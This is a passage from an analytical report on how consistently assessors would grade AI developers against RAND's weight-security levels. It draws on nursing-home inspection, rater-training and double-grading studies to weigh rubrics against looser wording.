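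The requirement is impossible to meet as written, because Level 4 is the highest that exists. An assessor could fail every developer that uses such hardware, or assume that RAND meant Level 4. RAND also cautions that conformity "may not be a sufficient requirement", so the assessor can't be sure that Level 4 is what it meant. A developer can keep weights on a completely isolated network instead, but RAND expects all production systems to use the specialized hardware. Stevens and colleagues would call this requirement an unenforceable security control.

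### Feasible, available and approved

Some measures apply only under conditions that the assessor must judge. At SL3, a developer must enforce its security policies through software "whenever feasible", instead of relying on employees to remember them. Suppose the developer has a written rule against unapproved USB devices but has not disabled the ports, because its researchers need them for test equipment. One assessor may call disabling the ports feasible because it is technically simple, while another may accept that it would disrupt too much work. RAND does not say how much disruption makes a control infeasible or who should decide.

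At SL4, developers must use confidential computing "when available". This technology protects data while a processor is using it, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered it important. RAND adds that the implementation must resist physical attacks, and said in 2024 that the versions for AI chips did not. An assessor who counted the technology as available because vendors sold it would fail a developer that had not adopted it, while one who applied RAND's further condition would conclude that no suitable version was available and the measure did not yet apply.

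An exception can also cover the most important cases. SL4 calls for "strict" control over which applications can run on devices with access. Each application needs a thorough review to rule out significant vulnerabilities, "unless an important business need exists". RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, but an AI developer could easily argue that it has an important business need for them. A lenient assessor would then accept them without the review.

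RAND gives the developer's security team discretion over how employees access the weights. At SL3, employees must use an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three suitable designs, but the security team may reject any of them or add others. One assessor could therefore pass any interface the team has formally approved, much as a CMMC assessor can accept a deadline the contractor chose. Another could test whether the interface makes theft difficult.

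The appendix gives good reason to run that test. RAND warns that code that returns only one weight at a time can leak the whole model if someone runs it often enough. It also notes that popular debugging and research tools give full access to the weights. A security team under pressure from researchers might approve such a tool, and two assessors who checked only for approval would agree that the recommendation was met, even though the tool exposed the weights.

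### Counting security layers

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It defines them as defenses "each believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". Each layer needs its own test, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the system's security.

The definition makes clear the purpose of a layer but not where one layer ends and another begins. A firewall and a program that detects unusual traffic could count as two layers or as parts of a single network defense. RAND also does not specify who must believe that a layer would survive, or how strong the evidence must be. Simulated attacks can help, because testers can start with access beyond one defense and try to break the next. But if they fail to break it in two weeks, assessors may still disagree about whether a more capable attacker would succeed.

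Shared components make independent layers harder to count at higher security levels. Two layers form one pair that might share a password system, administrator or power supply, while four form six pairs and eight form 28. An SL5 assessor therefore has many more chances to find a dependency that a colleague missed or considered harmless.

### Labels and precise measures

Some labels are vague even though their descriptions are specific. Only Appendix B gives RAND's minimum size for the SL3 security team and its SL4 figure of about 100 people or more.

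Other labels look clear but leave out part of the requirement. "Data centers are guarded or locked at all times" suggests that one lock is enough, but Appendix B requires at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public space to the machines. It also excludes security provided by the building's owner. Two assessors could give the same data center opposite grades if one read only the label and the other read Appendix B.

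RAND is precise about some difficult subjects, such as how many people may access the weights. At SL3, no more than 100 people may have output-limited access, which lets them run any code but restricts how much data they can take out. No more than 50 may have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. RAND doesn't introduce any of these numbers with "e.g.", so assessors with the same access list should usually agree. They might still differ over a developer that rotates 60 people through the isolated network in a year but never authorizes more than 45 at once.

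A recommendation can also combine precise and vague terms. Employees with access to the weights must undergo "extensive screening every six months". Assessors can easily check the dates, but one may expect "extensive" screening to include interviews and financial checks while another accepts a criminal records search.

### One developer, two careful assessors

Suppose a developer has 700 employees and a model whose weights occupy one terabyte. Two assessors, C and D, grade the same evidence against three SL3 measures.

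| Measure | What both assessors see | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface to the weights | 40 researchers can each extract one gigabyte of output a month | Met | Not met |
| Increased security team capacity | 31 employees and six full-time contractors | Not met | Met |
| Two independent security layers | An output limit and encryption, both managed through the same sign-on system | Met | Not met |

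Both assessors can quote RAND to support their grades for the interface. C cites a suggested arrangement that gives each researcher a gigabyte a month and limits the number of accounts to, "for example", 50. The developer stays within both limits. D cites another example from the same design, which limits total output to less than 1 percent of the weights a year. That limit is 10 gigabytes for this model, but the 40 researchers could together extract 480 gigabytes a year, or 48 percent of the weights.

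RAND argues that the monthly allowance would make theft too slow to be practical. One researcher would need about 83 years to copy the terabyte, but all 40 working together would need only 25 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a useful copy could be at least ten times smaller than the full weights. The group could steal a copy a tenth of the size in about ten weeks. D's grade seems better supported for a model of this size, but C followed RAND's suggested figures exactly.

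RAND's SL3 minimum is 5 percent of headcount, or 35 people here, but the wording does not make clear whether contractors count toward it. C counts only the 31 employees, because RAND bases the threshold on the organization's headcount. D also counts the contractors, for a total of 37, because RAND refers to the team's "capacity" and, at SL2, accepts a response team that is "internal or external".

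C also accepts the output limit and the encryption as two security layers, because breaking one would not by itself defeat the other. D points out that an attacker who took over the sign-on system could change the output limit and obtain the encryption keys. C replies that RAND itself recommends single sign-on at SL1, and that the developer must satisfy the lower levels to reach SL3. D answers that RAND does not require the most sensitive systems to use the same sign-on as the rest. Both understand the architecture and disagree only about what makes layers independent.

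Neither assessor would award SL3, but C reports one gap and D reports two different ones. If the developer hired five more people for its security team, C would pass it on all three measures, while D would still fail it on two. More evidence would not resolve these disputes, because C and D already agree on the facts.

### What RAND's experts disagreed about

C and D disagree about whether a developer meets a requirement, whereas RAND's 32 experts mainly disagreed about what the requirements should be. RAND describes the experts' disagreements in words and does not report a measure of agreement such as kappa.

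The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every class of attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

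A similar pattern appeared when the experts estimated which attacks were feasible. They agreed more about the three less capable classes of attacker than about the two most capable, and more about ordinary digital attacks than about physical intrusion, compromised suppliers and recruited employees. Secrecy probably explains some of this, since several national security experts said that most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

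RAND's scores for these attacks are rough averages of expert opinion, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass." Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and many saw draft scores or discussed them in workshops. The final scores therefore cannot show how closely the experts would have agreed if each had scored every attack independently.

A requirement can be easy to grade even when experts disagree about it. Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND nevertheless chose exact limits, so an assessor who thinks a limit of 100 people is far too high can still count 90 names and record "met". Experts could all support frequent compromise assessment, however, and still grade it differently if they interpret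 "frequent" differently.

When the wording is open to interpretation, an assessor's opinion about what RAND should require can influence the grade. The SL3 measure on decoys requires "effective honeypots", but RAND acknowledges that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. An assessor who shares that view could fail every developer on this measure, while one who considers honeypots useful might pass any decoy that triggers an alarm.

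The experts also debated whether limiting the output of systems with access to the weights is useful. Some considered it an excellent defense with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful. An assessor who held the second view might readily accept C's generous reading of the monthly allowance, because a stricter limit would seem pointless. The grade would then reflect the assessor's view of security policy as well as their reading of the text, as with the CVSS users who selected answers to reach the score they wanted.

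This influence is probably stronger at SL4 and SL5, where experts disagree more about the necessary protection and fewer organizations have set a precedent. RAND also found that measures that significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture were especially controversial at these levels. One such measure gives the security team "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises. Assessors who disagree about whether that is wise may also disagree about whether a team still has this power after management overrules it once.

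### Which features are likely to matter most?

Any ranking of the six features depends on judgment until several assessors grade the same developer and someone compares their results. The most useful criteria seem to be how far apart the interpretations are, how much of a verdict depends on them, and whether a closer reading would resolve the difference.

By these criteria, the requirement for independent security layers is probably the most serious problem. One assessor might count two layers where another counts one, and nothing else in Appendix B resolves the difference. Every verdict from SL3 upward depends on this count. The required number doubles at each level, so the problem grows at higher levels, where assessors already have fewer precedents.

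Equivalence clauses come next because a single grade can depend on more than 100 outside requirements. If one assessor fails a developer on SP 800-171 "or equivalent" and another passes it, readers cannot tell from the grades alone which requirement, substitute or revision caused the difference.

Discretion over interfaces also matters, because the interface determines how easily an employee could copy the weights. Other conditions, such as "whenever feasible", probably matter less when the developer has documented why it made an exception, because assessors would then be judging the same reason, even if some rejected it.

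Many of RAND's measures give indicative values, which usually leave only narrow room for disagreement. Assessors could settle most of these disputes by agreeing whether each example is a minimum, but not where RAND's examples conflict, as they do for output from a one-terabyte model. Degree words with no example, such as "frequent" in "frequent compromise assessment", leave more room, but RAND explains most of its measures well enough that few are this vague.

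Vague labels should matter least, because assessors can resolve them by reading Appendix B. But some assessors may not read it, since many participants in the research on CVSS had never read the CVSS documentation. A developer that copied only the labels from Chapter 6 into its audit instructions could cause many needless disagreements.

The order would change if the aim were to protect weights instead of making grades consistent. Whether sweeps happen every hour or every four hours may make little difference to a thief who attacks over the internet. An interface that the security team approved too readily could expose the whole model even if every assessor passed it.

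### The case for loose wording

RAND had good reasons not to specify everything exactly. Developers differ in size, buildings, suppliers and use of cloud services, and RAND wanted them to adapt its recommendations. It warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organization from its particular needs. For instance, if RAND had always required hourly patrols, a developer might pay for guards when continuous sensors would protect its building better.

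Exact rules can also become outdated. A limit of 10 gigabytes of output a year would be 1 percent of a one-terabyte model but only 0.1 percent of a model ten times larger. RAND sets its limit as a percentage of model size, so it adjusts automatically. Even so, RAND warns that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. It also expects its recommendations for AI-specific defenses to change quickly.

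Detailed text can cause problems when nobody updates it. One section contained 49 percent of the problems that Stevens and colleagues found in the tax standard. The tax agency had copied that section from older versions of a NIST catalog of security controls, which NIST had since updated twice. RAND avoids this problem when it refers to a standard by name instead of copying its requirements, but assessors may then disagree about which version applies.

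Corrections to standards can also take a long time. The researchers contacted the tax agency nine times over three months and received only automated replies. An expert on the electric-grid standard promised to bring up their recommendations, but the next edition could be years away. The payment-card council responded faster and had already adopted one recommendation in a draft of its next version. If RAND revises its benchmarks slowly, a phrase such as "when available" at least lets assessors consider new technology before the next edition.

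Loose wording may make some evasion harder. Stevens and colleagues describe organizations that rearrange their networks so that an audit covers fewer systems. A developer could similarly schedule an hourly patrol that passes the same three doors and ignores the rest of the building. An assessor with room for judgment could fail that patrol because it isn't a serious search for intruders, while an exact rule about the interval might require the assessor to pass it.

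These are strong arguments for allowing different methods but weaker ones for leaving the required result unclear. A small developer and a large one may need different tools to search for intruders, but both need to know whether a yearly search is enough. RAND's limit of 20 people with permission to copy weights shows that a recommendation can set the same result for every developer and still let each choose how to control access.

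Some of the loose wording provides no flexibility and benefits nobody, such as the reference to a sixth level in a four-level standard, or the two sample limits that produce opposite grades for the same model. Other terms involve a tradeoff. An exact definition of "independent" might help C and D agree, but it could also exclude a sound design that RAND's experts had not considered.

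## Would a written rubric make assessors agree?

Assessors C and D knew the same facts but disagreed about what RAND required. A rubric, or written rules for what evidence earns each grade, could settle such questions before either of them visits the developer. It would also give them more statements to check, and they could disagree about each one.

### Rewriting "frequent compromise assessment"

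RAND's SL3 measure "Frequent compromise assessment" is a good candidate for a rubric because assessors have only its label to interpret. A rubric writer would first divide the measure into determination statements, as SP 800-171A does for defense contractors, and then replace each degree word, such as "frequent", with a number. The rubric would also state whether examples are binding, which alternatives are acceptable, what evidence the assessor must see and what separates one grade from the next. The table shows an imaginary rubric of this kind, with illustrative values that do not come from RAND.

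| Part of the rubric | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Statement 1: scope | The developer keeps a complete list of systems that store the weights or control access to them. |
| Statement 2: frequency | It searches every listed system for signs of intrusion at least every 30 days. |
| Statement 3: content | Each search covers attackers' tools, unexplained accounts, altered system files and unusual outbound traffic. All four are required, and the developer may add others. |
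| Statement 4: follow-up | An analyst investigates every finding and records the outcome within seven days. |
| Acceptable equivalent | Continuous monitoring of the same systems for the same signs, if an analyst reviews the results at least every 30 days. |
| Evidence | Search records for the past 12 months, a list of systems drawn from network data, and one search repeated in front of the assessor. |
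| Met | All four statements are true, except that one search in the year may be up to seven days late. |
| Partly met | The list is complete and the systems that store weights pass, but another listed system fails a statement. |
| Not met | The list is incomplete, or a system that stores weights fails a statement. |
| Not assessed | The developer withholds the evidence. |

The last grade keeps withheld records separate from observed failures.

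The 30-day interval matches RAND's example of monthly sweeps for unauthorized devices at SL3, but the rubric's author could also have defended 14 days or 90. Two assessors who use the rubric would agree with its author, who may have misjudged what SL3 needs. If every assessment firm wrote its own rubric, assessors might agree within each firm but disagree between firms. The South African certification bodies similarly gave their auditors different instructions.

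Suppose a developer lists 60 systems and searches 57 of them every month. It searches the other three, which manage employees' logins, every 45 days. Under RAND's wording, one assessor could call this frequent while another objected to the three late systems. Both should record "partly met" under the rubric, because none of the three stores weights. That rating may be too generous, since a thief who controls the login systems might reach the weights through them.

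The rubric is also still vague in places. If an analyst closes an alert after two minutes, one assessor may count that as an investigation and another may not. The rubric adds the follow-up statement to RAND's label, which mentions only the assessment. The addition is sensible because a search offers little protection if nobody reads its findings, but it makes SL3 harder to reach than a literal reading of the label would.

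Dividing a measure into statements helps only if each statement is much easier to grade than the original measure. Suppose an assessor misgrades a measure 2 percent of the time, and the measure is then divided into four statements, all of which the developer must satisfy. If errors on the statements are independent, the assessor can misgrade each one only about 0.5 percent of the time to do as well as before. That seems achievable for a question about dates, but less likely for a question about whether an analyst investigated properly.

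### Who chooses the number?

Somebody has to decide on the 30 days. Revision 3 of SP 800-171 leaves blanks for many such values, called organization-defined parameters. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) points out that NIST does not set these values. NIST intends federal agencies to use the requirements in contracts and other agreements, so an agency can fill in the blanks for its contractors.

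The Pentagon office that runs CMMC objected in *Comment Template for Initial Public Draft of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3* (DoD CIO, 2023) that the blanks would let federal organizations set non-standard requirements for their own contracts, making the document "neither a standard nor scalable". DoD CIO (2024) later called the blanks unnecessary and argued that if NIST kept them, it should make clear that contractors fill them in, and could publish a range of acceptable values in case contractors chose badly.

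In April 2025 the Defense Department issued a memorandum setting its own values, including a requirement that contractors disable inactive accounts within 90 days, according to CompliancePoint's *Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST 800-171 r3*. Crowell & Moring's *DoD Specifies Implementation Requirements for NIST 800-171 Cyber Standard* (2025) said the memorandum might be a sign that the department would soon adopt Revision 3. But training material from DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, still described that revision as "not currently implemented" for CMMC, so no CMMC assessments yet show whether the values improve agreement.

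A departmental value would have helped with only one of the two disputes about inactive accounts. It would have given Candidate One a defined period, so assessors would only have had to decide whether its administrators disabled accounts in time. Candidate Two's dispute was about group accounts, and specifying a number of days could not have resolved it.

For weight security, a published range might be a reasonable compromise between letting each developer choose any interval and setting one for everybody. If the range were 7 to 45 days, for example, a developer could choose an interval that suits its systems, and the assessor would check the developer's practice against both that interval and the 45-day limit.

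Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as firewalls, has moved from general assurance levels toward criteria tailored to each type of product. A vendor could traditionally write its own list of security claims and choose one of seven levels, so two firewalls with the same level could have passed tests of different claims. Around 2010, the US scheme began shifting to protection profiles, each of which sets requirements and test activities for one type of product. In 2014, the countries that accept each other's certificates agreed to accept those above the lower levels only if the product was evaluated against a jointly developed profile.

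The equivalent for RAND's benchmarks might be a separate rubric for each of RAND's five environments, since assessors need different evidence for a research cluster than for a customer's server room. But a profile works best when many similar products exist. Few companies train frontier models, and each builds its systems differently, so a profile detailed enough to remove the need for judgment might fit only one company.

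### A RAND measure rewritten as a control

The SL5 Standard is the closest thing to a rubric for RAND's top level. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls. They quote controls from the catalog, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance on protecting AI models. Where they leave a blank, the organization chooses the value. Version 0.1 is a partial overlay because it concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips.

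One of its controls builds on a measure that RAND introduces at SL4. The control applies to "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network that hold the protected models.

| | RAND's measure | SL5 Standard, control SC-7(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Hardware-enforced limits on output rate" | Prevent exfiltration by physically limiting how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave |
| Size of the limit | No number in the label | Low enough to make theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales" |
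| Testing | Not mentioned in the label | Exfiltration tests, at a frequency the organization chooses |
| Exception | Not mentioned in the label | Other controls, if the model is not much larger than the outputs that must leave |

The control specifies where the limit applies, and an assessor can measure the data rate at that boundary, but it doesn't specify how low the rate must be. Thiergart and colleagues list the specific thresholds among their open questions.

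Assessors could defend very different limits. Suppose a model's weights occupy one terabyte. If an assessor thinks theft should take at least two years and the thief needs the full weights, the limit can be about 16 kilobytes per second. If a colleague thinks it should take ten years and assumes, as RAND advises, that a useful copy could be a tenth of the size, the limit falls to about 0.3 kilobytes per second. A developer with a limit of 5 kilobytes per second would pass with the first assessor and fail with the second, although both measured the same rate. A rubric would have to specify the number of years and the size of the smallest useful copy.

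Elsewhere the overlay is much more exact. Thiergart and colleagues require a connection between two facilities to have at least two network encryptors in series from different suppliers, which they define as different manufacturers. This makes independence workable to assess for one kind of security layer, which RAND's general definition does not. Two assessors could check from the purchase records whether the manufacturers differ. But both would miss a flaw in a chip that the two manufacturers bought from the same factory, and both would have to reject two products that one company had designed entirely separately.

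Documents that give exact numbers can also conflict. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues set the interval for rescreening staff at 18 months for the least sensitive positions and 13 months for the most sensitive. RAND requires screening every six months for employees with access to the weights. A developer that rescreened its most trusted staff every 13 months would meet the SL5 Standard's requirement but miss a measure that RAND's SL5 includes. Assessors who agreed about the facts would reach opposite grades on rescreening if one used the SL5 Standard and the other used RAND's report.

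The overlay also contains degree words and equivalence clauses. Shielded equipment racks must reduce radio signals by 100 decibels across a stated range of frequencies "or equivalent". People must review either all data that the screening software quarantines or a sample "sufficient to validate detection effectiveness". The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and MORSECORP's score of 104 is a reason to doubt that it does.

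### Grading AI developers from public documents

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposes seven criteria for grading the policies in which AI developers explain how they will keep risks acceptable. Graders would give each criterion a letter from A to F, using 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. The paper suggests applying the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then grade again.

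The paper proposes a rubric but does not test how closely graders agree when using it. The earlier experiments suggest that graders would easily distinguish an A from an F but often disagree over neighboring grades. The rubric also grades written policies, so a developer could earn an A for a policy that its engineers do not follow.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023, using only the companies' public disclosures. The average score for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

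A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. A developer that kept its defenses secret, as RAND advises at SL4, could therefore receive the same zero as one with no security.

Relying on public evidence may well improve reliability, because all assessors can consult the same documents and easily recognize a missing disclosure. They could still differ if one found a blog post that another missed. But near-perfect agreement on scores of zero for missing disclosures would be almost no evidence of how hard the weights are to steal. To grade the protection itself, assessors need access to confidential records, even if they publish only the grades.

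### Thirty-one vague standards

The strongest evidence against detailed rubrics comes from nursing homes. In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for them, including one on a "homelike environment" and another on dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected inspectors to apply these standards unreliably, but concluded that the standards were much more reliable than the American rules, which numbered over 500 at the federal level by 1986.

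In Australia, an experienced nurse inspected each of 50 homes at the same time as the government's team to measure how well their ratings agreed. The two sides did not discuss the standards during the visit, and each rated every standard as met, action required or urgent action required. They gave identical ratings on the homelike environment in 88 percent of homes, and the reliability coefficient for total scores was 0.93. About half of the disagreements arose because the two sides collected different information, and half because they interpreted a standard differently.

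Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared these results with earlier American studies.

| Inspections compared | Homes | Time between visits | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and federal teams, Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of all the violations found |
| Two state teams, Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the first team's violations |
| State and independent teams, New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of all the violations found |

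They attribute the difference to how inspectors cope with too many rules. State rules brought the total above a thousand in most places, and inspectors forgot some of them. A team would form an overall impression of a home, agree on its main problems and then look for regulations to cite. The leader marked everything else "met", often without evidence. One team passed a home on all its dietary rules because the problems were too serious to examine in the time available and it wanted a dietician to return later.

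Random sampling caused similar trouble. American inspectors had to choose residents at random, but some secretly added a resident who seemed neglected, or one who was convenient to interview. Four nurses once spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample.

The Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss each one. They listed the positives and negatives they found, and had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. When they were unsure what a word such as "privacy" meant, they asked what mattered to the resident. Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that inspectors will agree more readily on whether residents like their food than on an abstract definition of good food.

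### How large was the Australian advantage?

The Australian and American figures measure different things, because the 88 percent includes homes that both sides passed, while the American percentages count only violations. If each Wisconsin inspection had covered 500 rules, the two teams would have given the same rating about 96 percent of the time, which is higher than the Australian figure, because both teams passed nearly everything.

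It is fairer to compare the two countries on violations alone. The Australian homes in the study met an average of 18 of the 31 standards. If the two sides agreed on 88 percent of all ratings, both would have cited about three quarters of the unmet standards that either cited. This estimate treats the two failing grades as one. The comparable figure for Tennessee is about 9 percent, because the second team found twice as many violations as the first.

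The Australian inspectors still do better, but much of the gap may be due to timing. When two American teams visited together, as in Australia, their figure was 58 percent. The large number of failures also raises the Australian estimate. Two inspectors who each picked 13 of the 31 standards at random would agree on about a quarter of the standards that either one picked, whereas random picks from hundreds of rules would hardly overlap.

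Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", since all the studies were small and had design flaws. They also accept that a longer list of rules gives inspectors more ways to record the same problem under different headings, though they reply that this doesn't make inconsistent treatment any better for the home. They suspect that inspectors from different Australian states would have agreed less than those in the study, who were compared only with others trained in the same state.

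### Would broad criteria work for weight security?

The warning about too many rules probably applies to assessments of AI developers. If a rubric used NIST's 320 statements for SP 800-171 and split each of the 100 or so other measures behind an SL3 verdict into four statements, an assessor would have more than 700 to check. Under time pressure, she might well mark most of them "met" based on an overall impression.

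AI security assessors would find it harder to agree on outcomes. Nursing-home residents can tell an inspector whether they feel respected, but nobody can confirm that a thief has not copied the weights, and the results of simulated attacks depend on the attackers' skill and budget. The Australian inspectors also shared a professional culture with the people they inspected. Many of the inspectors were nurses, and 93 percent of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. AI security has no comparable shared training for SL4 and SL5, and RAND's experts disagreed about what those levels need.

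Depth of inspection is the most important difference. Braithwaite and Braithwaite suggest that the Australian process may have been reliable partly because it was shallow. To rate residents' control over their own money, inspectors asked staff how the system worked, looked at documents and talked to residents, and different inspectors usually reached the same rating. A full audit of the accounts might have uncovered fraud, but an inspector who did one would have disagreed with a colleague who didn't. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10 percent or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed these errors. Agreement based on shallow inspection is especially dangerous in weight security, because attackers look for weaknesses that assessors missed.

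The nursing-home evidence therefore supports a short rubric more than it supports vague measures. RAND's requirement for independent security layers needs a rubric, as do equivalence clauses that can contain more than 100 unstated decisions, but its 20-person limit on who may copy the weights does not. The rubric could cover perhaps a dozen such measures at first, with others added only where assessors turned out to disagree.

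Dropping unreliable items is a more tempting way to shorten a rubric. Braithwaite and Braithwaite cite a British study of 48 residential care homes in which the reliability coefficient rose from 0.38 to 0.67 when the researchers kept only the most reliable items. Doing the same for weight security could remove the measures that matter most, since it would probably drop independent security layers and keep screen locks.

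A rubric could also borrow the Australian practice of writing down positives and negatives before choosing a rating. If assessors had to record evidence for and against every grade, they could not mark a measure "met" without examining it. This would take time, which is another reason to keep the list of statements short. Australian teams originally had to justify all 31 ratings in writing, and their reports often exceeded 50 pages. In 1990 the government let them group the standards under seven headings, which reduced the reports to about ten pages.

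### Meeting the rubric without the protection

Once a developer knows exactly what earns a grade, it can aim for the grade instead of securing the weights. American nursing-home managers told Braithwaite and Braithwaite that they liked detailed protocols because they could prepare records to match. "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance," one source explained. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could raise the count by wheeling in residents who were asleep.

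A developer could also meet the illustrative rubric for compromise assessment with a weak search. It could run an outdated scanner every 30 days, check for all four signs of intrusion and promptly investigate the few alerts. Both assessors would record "met", even though a competent intruder could remain undetected for a year. Under RAND's looser wording, at least one of them might have objected that this was not a serious assessment.

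A rubric can make the better assessor look unreliable. In a New York study that Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe, inspectors had to judge from a patient's chart whether a bedsore was improving. One inspector watched staff treat the patient and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators classified this as a departure from the protocol because the instructions called only for a chart review.

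A separate field for such findings would reduce the conflict. The assessor would grade the four statements as written, then record whether the searches seemed capable of finding an intruder, and why. Researchers could measure agreement on the two judgments separately. A reader would learn more from seeing "met" beside "unlikely to detect a skilled attacker" than from either entry alone. The scheme would still need a rule for how the second judgment affected the verdict.

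For some measures, a performance test could replace part of this judgment. Before the monthly search, a trusted outsider could plant ten harmless traces of an intrusion on systems the developer had agreed to include, without telling the analysts where they were. The rubric might require the analysts to find eight. Two assessors could hardly disagree about the count, and an outdated scanner would probably fail the test. The outsider would have to invent new traces each time, much as the payment-card council keeps changing its test systems.

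## How much can training and second assessors add?

Even a careful rubric leaves assessors some words to interpret, such as "investigates" in the rule that an analyst must follow up every finding. They can settle many of these questions in advance by grading the same practice case and comparing their reasons. A second assessor can also catch what the first missed. Both remedies take considerable work, and either can lead assessors to agree on a wrong answer.

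### How a calibration session works

Suppose five assessors are preparing to apply RAND's SL3 requirement for two independent security layers. A facilitator sends them all the same practice file, which describes the design that assessors C and D disagreed about. That design puts an output limit and encryption behind one sign-on system. Working alone, each assessor grades the design and writes down the evidence and the passage in RAND's text that they based the grade on. Nobody can change a grade after submitting it.

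The facilitator then reveals all five grades at once. Suppose three assessors recorded "met" and two recorded "not met". The two speak first, so that the majority doesn't settle the question just by outnumbering them. If one of them misread a network diagram, the group can correct the mistake. If the others still disagree about whether a shared sign-on system means the defenses aren't independent, they need a ruling, such as "two defenses count as one layer if a single stolen account can disable both". Someone records the ruling and its reasons, and later assessors have to follow it.

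Finally, each assessor works alone to grade a new case, where the two defenses have separate sign-on systems but one backup administrator can log in to both. Assessors who understood the ruling should not pass it, but those who only remember that shared sign-on is bad may do so. A single new case might be easier than the practice case, so it is better to use several and compare the results with cases the same assessors graded before the session.

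Assessors could agree on the ruling and still be wrong, so someone would have to check it against other evidence, such as whether testers in simulated attacks got past both defenses using a single account.

### What studies of training have found

Psychologists who study workplace ratings have tested a similar exercise called frame-of-reference training, in which trainers give raters a standard of performance for each dimension they will rate (*Beyond rating accuracy*, 2024). In *Rater training revisited* (2012), Roch, Woehr and colleagues pooled over four times as many studies as a 1994 review and concluded that the training makes ratings more accurate. This is only indirect evidence about agreement, because a rater can become more accurate and still differ from a colleague.

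Other studies are less encouraging. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they judged trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. *Rater training* notes that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, so training could easily look effective. Repeated practice ratings still improved accuracy against a stricter control group. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) retested raters after two weeks without practice, but an assessor of AI developers might go months between assignments.

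*Reducing interrater variability and improving health care* (Tuijn, Janssens and colleagues, 2012) pooled 57 studies of attempts to increase agreement among health-care professionals. The average gain, expressed as a regression coefficient, was 0.13 for improving the diagnostic instrument, 0.09 for training its users and 0.10 for doing both. Improvements to highly technical instruments produced a gain of 0.52. RAND's written criteria have little in common with such instruments, so the 0.13 average may overstate what a better rubric would add.

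A later experiment is closer to security assessment because the participants were inspectors who used written criteria. In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014) had Dutch nursing-home inspectors rate risk on a four-grade scale. They randomly assigned inspectors to the existing instrument or a revised one, which listed good practices instead of failings and made inspectors check every item. Fifteen inspectors then attended a consensus meeting, where they judged four cases alone, had 30 minutes to agree on the order of severity, and repeated the exercise for another criterion. Afterward they graded 16 new cases with the existing instrument.

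The table shows the reliability of a single inspector's grades and the difference between the average grade and a reference grade set by experts. A positive difference means the inspectors were stricter than the experts.

| Condition | Reliability, staff professionalism | Reliability, pressure ulcers | Distance from reference, professionalism | Distance from reference, pressure ulcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
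| Existing instrument | 0.47 | 0.35 | −0.26 | −0.06 |
| Revised instrument | 0.48 | 0.40 | +0.77 | +0.43 |
| Existing instrument, after the meeting | 0.59 | 0.54 | +0.85 | +0.37 |

The inspectors agreed more after the meeting, but they also became too strict. On professionalism, they were too strict by most of a grade. Tuijn and colleagues conclude that the meeting also improved validity, because the inspectors' grades correlated better with the experts'. The meeting did improve how the inspectors ranked the cases, but assessors who rank developers correctly can still be strict enough to fail some that deserve SL3.

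The revised instrument did little to improve reliability, and inspectors differed more in strictness than before. Only nine inspectors used it, without training, so this is weak evidence against rubrics but a good reason to train people when introducing one. The meeting also revealed habits that new wording might not have changed. Some inspectors never gave "no risk" on principle, while others avoided "very high risk" to keep an institution's goodwill.

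The meeting may explain only part of the gain that followed it. Ten of the 25 inspectors did not attend, and no comparison group graded the new cases without a meeting. The new cases were similar but not identical to the old ones, so they may have been easier to agree on.

### What a second assessor adds

In independent double grading, two assessors grade the same evidence without seeing each other's work. The organizers then need a rule for combining the grades. Suppose that each assessor has an 80 percent chance of noticing a real gap and a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing a measure that the developer meets, and that their errors are independent.

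| Rule | Chance of catching a real gap | Chance of wrongly failing a measure |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 80% | 2% |
| Majority vote of three | 90% | 0.1% |
| Fail if either of two assessors reports a gap | 96% | 4% |
| Two assessors, and an adjudicator who settles every split correctly | 96% | 0.04% |

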